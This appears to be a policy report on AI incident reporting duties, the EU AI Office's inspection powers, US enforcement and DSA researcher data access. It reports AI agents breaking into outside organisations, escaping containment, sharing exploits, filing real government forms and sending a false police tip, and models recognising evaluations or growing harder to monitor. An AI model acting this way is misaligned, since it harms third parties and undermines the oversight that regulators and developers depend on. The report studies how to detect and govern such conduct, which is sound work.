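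According to the same Euractiv article, OpenAI did not report another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis (2026) had written in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that it did. Euractiv's version is more plausible because it separates the two cases and identifies the Hugging Face case as the one OpenAI reported. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly.

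Late disclosure is a related problem. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI, after finding that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

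### Anthropic's disclosures

In the summer of 2026, one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and the AI Office has questioned the company about it (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Anthropic published a detailed account of the break-ins.

Anthropic disclosed more cases in October, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

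In the other case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied, would have started only in late September. Shorter deadlines speed up reporting but not detection, which depends on the provider's own logs and alerts.

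Neither case looks reportable under the laws in the table. Nobody was injured, and twenty unprocessed forms are not serious harm to property. Still, a regulator would want to know that a model had mistaken a live government website for a practice page, because the same mistake could next involve a payment or a prescription.

### Narrow or wide duties

Gailmard and colleagues propose two tiers of reporting. At first, companies would have to report only narrowly defined, very severe events. They could report less severe harms voluntarily, which would keep compliance costs low and may build enough trust for them to report embarrassing incidents.

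They argue that if a reporting duty is broad or ambiguous, some companies will disclose as little as they can, while others will protect themselves by reporting everything. The regulator then receives either too little information or many poor reports, which it may not have the staff to read. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

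Gailmard and colleagues draw on reporting systems for medicines, medical devices, consumer products, transport and digital security, which gave regulators information that only companies, doctors or other insiders had. The history of these systems supports both tiers. Even the fairly narrow reporting duty on American medical device manufacturers has produced many incomplete reports. In American aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports instead of the regulator. On this evidence, a longer mandatory list would not by itself produce better information, and people will voluntarily report their mistakes if they trust the recipient.

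Transport and medicine also differ from frontier AI in how many people can report incidents. Millions of doctors, patients and pilots can report to those systems, so regulators can learn from many small events even if each person reports rarely. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. If one of them decides not to volunteer an incident inside its own laboratory, an employee willing to take the risk may be the only other person who can report it.

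GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, also recommends independent investigations of the more serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements. Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

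Near misses matter because serious accidents are rare. A regulator that waits for deaths may see one case in several years and learn little about which safeguards usually fail. Twenty cases in which an AI agent nearly escaped containment would show whether the same weakness recurs and which controls stopped the agent.

The Code already gives near misses a limited role. Hennis found that three of its measures mention them. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and must reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model if near misses suggest that the model's risks may no longer be acceptable. The AI Office may therefore eventually hear about a near miss, but only if the provider judges it important enough to change one of these documents.

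American agencies have gone further, but only with voluntary guidance. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They treat an event as ordinary cybersecurity if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

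Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the escape at OpenAI would surely be one too. The definition covers what was dangerous about both cases and does not require an injury. But the practices are voluntary, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The White House's new task force on advanced AI has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has asked an official to design a disclosure process.

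Companies have a good reason to hesitate before filing a candid report. It shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which Hoefer notes is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A legal non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still use the facts in the report. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

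Politics has affected the reporting threshold in California. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Since the attack, the company's leaders have publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to be narrow only at first, and a narrow duty need not depend on injury. Lawmakers could also require a report whenever an AI agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not the developer has released the model. Such break-ins are easy to recognise, and reporting them would seldom require a judgement about fundamental rights or the seriousness of property damage. This requirement would have covered the break-ins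 at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered. Developers could report lesser failures of control through a confidential, voluntary system. If agents become so numerous that reports of break-ins overwhelm the regulator, it could use the data it has collected to set a higher threshold.

### How many past incidents show signs of a report

Better evidence on how existing duties work would help to settle this dispute. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) sought such evidence for *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned failures of AI in use. They then removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance, which left 480 incidents.

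A program then searched the reports' text, along with details such as severity and how the incident came to light, for signs that a company had done what nine provisions require. Two come from the AI Act, and the rest from NIST's voluntary risk framework and EU data protection law. For Article 73, the program looked for a sign of high severity and evidence that someone had formally reported the incident.

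It found no evidence of such a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied the article. In 77.1% of all 480 incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires of providers of high-risk systems. Some kind of recall, suspension or withdrawal did result from 57.5% of incidents, though mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

Article 73 had not taken effect when any of these incidents happened, and the earliest ones predate the AI Act by four years, so the 82.9% does not show that companies broke the law. The program also searched public accounts, mostly news, while companies usually report to regulators in private. A journalist who writes about a faulty hiring tool may never learn that its maker reported it to a regulator. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect poor public records, and that they did not make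 legal findings.

The study also does not show how many of the 480 incidents would have met the legal definition of a serious incident. A severity label in a database is a rough substitute for a legal judgment about, for example, whether an error indirectly led to a breach of fundamental rights. Finding out would require lawyers to apply each law's definition to the same incidents, ideally working separately so that readers could see how often they disagreed.

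In the study, companies met the monitoring requirement at least partly in 87.5% of the incidents they found through their own monitoring, but in only 5.3% of those that outsiders found. However, companies found just 24 of the incidents this way. The program also used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so a company that found its own fault was almost bound to score better. Mumtaz and colleagues add that companies probably fix many faults they find themselves before anyone else hears of them, which keeps those cases out of the database.

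## How regulators inspect models and providers

If a company quietly finds and fixes a fault, the fault may never reach a public database, but the company's files usually contain evidence of it, such as a failed test or a hurried change to the product. A regulator that can demand those files does not have to wait for a report. In the EU, the AI Office has this power over models, and national authorities have similar powers over most products built on them. The AI Office's powers took effect in August 2026, and in the first four months it used them mainly to ask questions.

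### Which body inspects what

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. For products, who enforces the rules depends mostly on who developed the underlying model. The table combines the rule and exceptions in RGPD's *Article 75* with the Commission's summary of who enforces what.

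| What needs inspecting | Who inspects it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| A product from the model's own developer, such as ChatGPT | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A product built on another company's model, such as the housing office's chatbot | National market surveillance authority |
| AI in goods that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, and AI from police, border authorities or financial institutions | National authority, even if the developer also made the model |
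| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that enforcement under the Act is still mostly national and may turn out uneven. Some faults also concern both national and EU regulators. If the housing chatbot mishandles disability evidence because of the laboratory's model, the national authority can question the software firm, but the firm may know little about the model. Under *Article 75* as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, an authority that could not get the model information it needed for a high-risk system could ask the AI Office, which had to supply what it considered relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its own powers over the laboratory.

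### What national inspectors can do

National authorities work under Regulation 2019/1020, a general EU law on product checks that suits physical goods such as toys and kettles better than software. It lets inspectors arrive unannounced, enter business premises, and buy samples under a false identity to take them apart. A clause of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows them to carry out the unannounced inspections and sampling remotely.

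For a chatbot, a "sample" could be an ordinary account that an inspector opens without mentioning the regulator. This power is useful because the inspector then sees the version that customers get. A provider that knows it is dealing with a regulator could supply a more careful version.

The law firm CMS adds that authorities can obtain the data a company used to train and test a high-risk system. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have already tried testing and auditing with the provider's data and documents, according to the website of another law firm, Mishcon de Reya. This restriction probably matters less than it would for conventional software. The housing chatbot's code would show its instructions and filters, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which the software firm may not have.

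Most of these powers apply in few cases so far, because the main duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027. Until then, national inspectors mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its labelling rules. The European Commission warns that even this enforcement depends on member states naming their authorities and giving them enough staff.

### The AI Office's steps, from dialogue to fines

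The AI Office's powers over models get stronger in steps.

| Step | Legal basis | When it is available | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | None needed | At any time | Decline to take part |
| Request for information | Article 91 | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | Ask for more time |
| Alert from expert panel | Article 90 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | Respond at whatever step follows |
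| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | Information so far is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Object to a particular outside expert |
| Ordered measures, up to recall | Article 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Be heard first; offer binding commitments |
| Fine | Article 101 | The breach was intentional or negligent | Answer preliminary findings, see the file, go to court |

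The AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which says they may intensify now that the office has formal powers. Models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so dialogue may be almost all the office can do about them for now.

**Requests for information.** Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission can demand the documentation that model providers are required to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

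The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert gives the office a strong reason to test the model itself, but does not oblige it to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then lets the European Commission request access to the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during use. This access can be at least as extensive as what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds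 so that delays don't spoil the tests, and can have the provider switch off logs that would record what the inspectors did.

The provider has some protection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must state the components, conditions and time limit. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the provider can submit reasons to doubt their independence.

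Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to order compliance oddly covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The power to restrict or recall a model has no such condition, but a decision to use it without first testing the model would probably be harder to defend in court.

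Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights of EU product law. The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it decides. If a provider offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a formal finding against them.

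**Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1%.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read a fuller file but must keep it confidential. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, but the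 total normally cannot exceed ten years.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence initially points to a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. "Simple" seems to describe the request's legal force. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that does not answer gets a second request, and only then risks a fine for not responding.

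More than 30 companies had to answer questions about how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer a second set about how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

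The August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). This was a reasonable way to reach companies that had ignored earlier letters. But developers whose models had broken out that summer may have received formal questions later than companies without comparable incidents. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any requests.

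At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model months earlier, before the AI Office could compel any provider to grant access.

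On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the break-ins. This was eleven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on how far people can still monitor advanced models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

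In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or possibly January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far, so the first case may be decided on the research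 exemption before anyone examines the companies' safety work.

### What an inspector should ask for

A company can answer an open question such as "How do you monitor use after release?" with a polished essay drafted by good lawyers. The August requests, as Virkkunen describes them, seem to have consisted largely of such questions, which are a reasonable start for an office that needs to learn how dozens of companies work. To find a fault that a company has missed or played down, an inspector needs records made for a purpose other than answering the regulator, and a second source to compare them with.

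| Evidence | What it can show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs for dates that the inspector picks | What the model did, including actions that triggered no alert | Records from the other side, such as a hacked company's server logs |
| All internal test results, including failed and abandoned tests | What the provider knew before release | Rerun a few of the tests |
| Dated records of changes to the model, product and filters | Whether a fault began or ended with an update | Release notes and the dates of user complaints |
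| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem and who decided to go ahead | Internal messages from the same week; reports from whistleblowers |

Raw logs matter because a company's summary contains only what the company has noticed. If a regulator had asked OpenAI for a list of known incidents before the company noticed its models sharing exploits, even an honest list would have omitted the sharing.

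The inspector, not the provider, should choose which logs to read. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about medication. An inspector who reads 3,000 such conversations, picked at random, and finds no bad answer can be about 95% confident that the claim is true. If she finds 12, the claim is almost certainly false, because she would expect fewer than three on average if it were true. Neither conclusion holds if the provider picked the conversations. The inspector also needs to check that the list she samples from is complete, for instance by comparing its size with the provider's billing or server records.

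Internal messages can reveal more than test scores. An inspector who asked only for scores before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update would have missed the expert testers' doubts about it.

The AI Office's powers are weakest on interviews. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act mention neither interviews nor visits to a company's offices, while the DSA lets the Commission do both when it investigates a very large platform. The AI Office may have broader powers when it inspects a product. The older text of Article 75 gave it all the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems such as ChatGPT, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the July amendments as expanding its powers further. It could therefore gain the right to enter OpenAI's premises to inspect ChatGPT but not to inspect the model inside it. In the meantime, it can ask a company in writing what named employees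 knew and compare the answers with information from whistleblowers.

An inspector should tell the provider to preserve material before requesting it, because some logs last only weeks and a company can tell from a detailed request which records matter.

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other civil society organisations also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask for the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations. Computing power is a good candidate for verification because other companies often hold part of the evidence, such as a cloud provider's invoices.

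### When the model recognises the inspector

Testing a model directly avoids relying on evidence selected by the provider, but a model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than it would afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

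The 96% figure does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. It also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly too. In the OpenAI study of simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 could usually tell conventional tests from real conversations, which is more worrying. Together, the two results suggest that a regulator should not treat good behaviour in a conventional test as strong evidence of good behaviour in use.

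Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel engines had software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to examine real use. Inspectors could read logs, which involves no test, or simulate deployment using real conversations, as OpenAI did. Both methods need the provider's logs, so the AI Office would have to combine a request for information with an evaluation. An undercover account also helps if a provider treats inspectors differently from other users, but not if the model recognises artificial questions.

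The access rules also allow experiments. Inspectors who can change a model's internal state could try to suppress whatever lets it detect a test, then check whether it behaves worse. If it behaved much worse, that would be a clear warning. If its behavior didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the suppression might have failed or altered other things as well. The AI Office would need people who can do this research, and there aren't many of them.

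AI agents are harder to inspect because their behaviour depends so much on their surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had tested the system only in Anthropic's offices would have missed these failures.

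Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents or step in when necessary. The Commission's regulation provides for companies to share information in real time or close to it, by a method and for a period the Commission sets. A feed of serious alerts from the few companies with the most capable agents would be easier to manage than a feed of conversations and would expose far less private data.

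### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The two figures may come from different dates or ways of counting.

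Either way, the team is small for the job. If ten people spent two months on a thorough evaluation of one model, a unit of 36 with no other work could complete about 21 a year. But the unit also has to read incident reports, answer companies' questions and check updates to models, which providers often change several times a year. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, although some of the 160 might work elsewhere in the office.

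Outside experts could supply some of the expertise that regulators lack. A regulator rarely needs a specialist in virus design or industrial control systems all year, and may struggle to match a laboratory's pay. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts and appoint from it without a new selection, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. This could save months when a model has just done something alarming.

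The main difficulty in appointing experts is making sure they are independent. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, because they learned by working with the companies that make them. Christoph calls the pool of qualified evaluators even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

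Contracted experts also take what they have learned with them when the contract ends. The AI Office therefore needs enough permanent staff to decide what to test, to notice when an expert's report leaves something out, and to remember what a company promised two years earlier. Hiring outsiders for particular tests makes more sense than handing them whole investigations.

### What American authorities can demand

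The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, but some of its general consumer-protection powers cover more of a company's business. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, what they do with personal data from conversations, and how they make money from users' engagement.

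The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. This suits monitoring because seven companies have to answer similar questions and the agency can compare their replies. The power does not include access to a model, and a study can be slow. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. Few of the AI products on sale at the start of a study that long would still be on sale at the end.

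Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states.

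If these suits survive the early stages, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge will settle disputes about what the company has to hand over. The AI Office cannot clearly compel such testimony. Some of the evidence may also become public, which seldom happens during a European investigation. But a lawsuit begins after people say they have been harmed, and many suits end in a settlement that leaves most of the documents sealed. The states' lawyers will also look for evidence of deception, which may not show how often the chatbot goes wrong.

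### Depth, speed and secrecy

A thorough European case can take years as well. The Commission opened proceedings against the platform X under the DSA in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers, but did not impose its first fine, of €120 million, until December 2025. Christoph thinks the early DSA cases changed companies' behaviour long before any fine, because they showed that the Commission would use its powers. If he is right, a prompt formal request has some effect even when the case itself moves slowly.

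This is a reason to rely less on informal dialogue after a serious incident. Dialogue is quick, may be more candid, and suits questions about what a rule means. But the penalty for misleading answers applies most clearly to formal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already gathered documents for the AI Office voluntarily, so answering a short formal request as soon as the office's powers took effect would have taken them little extra work.

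Formal requests are a heavier burden for smaller companies, which may have no compliance team. The Commission partly allows for this through the Code of Practice. Under its guidelines, it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code, and other companies should expect more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign, but whether a company has signed is a poor guide to risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed and both had models break into other organisations. Requests should depend on how capable a model is and what has already gone wrong with it. A small firm with a modest model could then receive fewer questions.

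Deep access also creates a security risk, because keeping a copy of a leading model's weights on a government server would give spies and criminals another place to steal them from. Inspectors can avoid most of this risk by working on the provider's own machines, with the provider's logging of their work switched off, but they then rely on the provider to have set up the right model. One way to check is to give the same prompts to the inspected model and to an ordinary paid account, and look for differences that chance cannot explain.

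Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the AI Office. Virkkunen would not name the companies that received the August requests, and the public knows the questions only from interviews, speeches and press reports. The answers may well contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but most of the standard questions would not. If the Commission published those questions, researchers and downstream providers could point out what it had forgotten to ask.

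## Researchers' access to a service's data under EU law

Researchers outside government have mostly had to rely on data that companies choose to share and can stop sharing. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its widely used transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. This right will cover ChatGPT from January 2027.

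### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give access "without undue delay". They need not belong to a university or institute, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and need it to study a "systemic risk".

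Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic debate, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, and several other civil society groups used Article 40(12) to ask platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country.

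This works for social media, where most of the material is public. ChatGPT has no public feed, so researchers will probably learn little through Article 40(12) that they could not learn by opening an account.

Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of such data, including what individual users saw, how moderators handled posts, and the results of experiments on new features. A regulator must first approve the researchers and their project, which makes them "vetted researchers".

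### From application to data

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that enforces the DSA nationally. The coordinator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment decides on the application. For most large services, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which sends an initial assessment to the coordinator making the decision. In *Article 40 DSA* (2025), Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to do this because it expects many applications.

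An applicant must show that:

- every member of the team belongs to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research for its public-interest mission
- they are independent of commercial interests (disclosing a commercial tie is not enough)
- they have disclosed who funds the research
- they can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- they need this data, for this period, to answer their question
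- the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or a company's measures against them
- they will publish the results free of charge

Each approval covers one project and one service. A team that wants to compare ChatGPT with Google Search has to apply twice, and a researcher who joins later needs a new application.

The delegated regulation took effect on 29 October 2025 and added most of the deadlines in this table.

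| Step | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator assesses the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons | A "reasoned request" to the company, or an explained refusal |
| The company asks for changes | 15 days | It must propose another way to provide suitable data |
| The coordinator answers the company | 15 days | The request stands or changes |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days to ask, 20 to appoint a mediator, up to 40 to finish | The coordinator may decline, and the outcome does not bind it |
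| The company gives access | The date in the reasoned request | Researchers can start work |

If every step took as long as the rules allow, the dispute would end almost eight months after the application.

A company can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations can justify changing how researchers get the data, but not automatically refusing access. A company that thinks the researchers are entitled to nothing may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

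The coordinator also decides how the company hands over the data. It can allow a secure file transfer or require a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system where researchers analyse data without taking copies. The company or a third party can run this system. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who looked at what, and provide enough computing power. The company must explain the data, for instance with a codebook that defines each field.

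### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold for designation. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), this figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, over the six months to 31 March 2026. The Commission publishes such figures without vouching for how companies calculate them.

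The DSA's definition of a search engine covers services that let users enter queries and return results "in any format", as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months before the decision. It can therefore include ChatGPT, which writes answers instead of listing links as a conventional search engine does. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

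PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties. Coimisiún na Meán will decide on requests for ChatGPT data because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.

It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary chats, in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, so the rules do not automatically cover a company's private features. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

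Their argument seems strong for factual questions about elections or health, because people type these into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches, and a wrong answer does the same harm either way. The argument is weaker for weeks of private conversation in which ChatGPT never searches and gradually encourages a delusion. Researchers may want those conversations most, but OpenAI would have its best legal argument for withholding them.

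OpenAI could also challenge the designation itself, but Amazon and Zalando both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court, according to Peers. Both have appealed.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at an Estonian university wants to know whether ChatGPT gave Russian speakers worse information about Estonia's March 2027 parliamentary election than it gave Estonian speakers. The team will check only facts about voting, such as dates, eligibility and how to vote online, because it can compare these with official sources. Its application for data concerns a risk to elections, which is among the systemic risks the DSA lists.

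The team first has to explain why it needs private data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to consider whether public data would be enough. The researchers should ask ChatGPT the same questions in both languages from ordinary accounts, but this would not show what voters asked or how many of them got a wrong answer.

The application could request the following:

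| Data | Why the team needs it | Privacy safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question and ChatGPT's answer | To judge accuracy | OpenAI removes names and contact details, and leaves out the rest of the conversation |
| Language and country | To compare the two groups | No town or address |
| Week and model version | To link errors to updates | No exact time |
| Whether ChatGPT searched the web, and which sites it cited | To find where an error came from | OpenAI removes links to personal pages |
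| Weekly number of election questions in each language | To estimate how many people got wrong answers | OpenAI withholds very small totals |
| Dates of changes to instructions and filters for election topics | To see whether a fix reached both languages | A summary of each change, without the exact wording |

CDT Europe (2023), a digital rights group, lists totals among the data that researchers need to study systemic risks. With totals, researchers can estimate the scale of a problem from a sample. For example, if 8% of sampled answers in Russian were wrong and the service gave 20,000 answers in Russian, about 1,600 of them would have been wrong.

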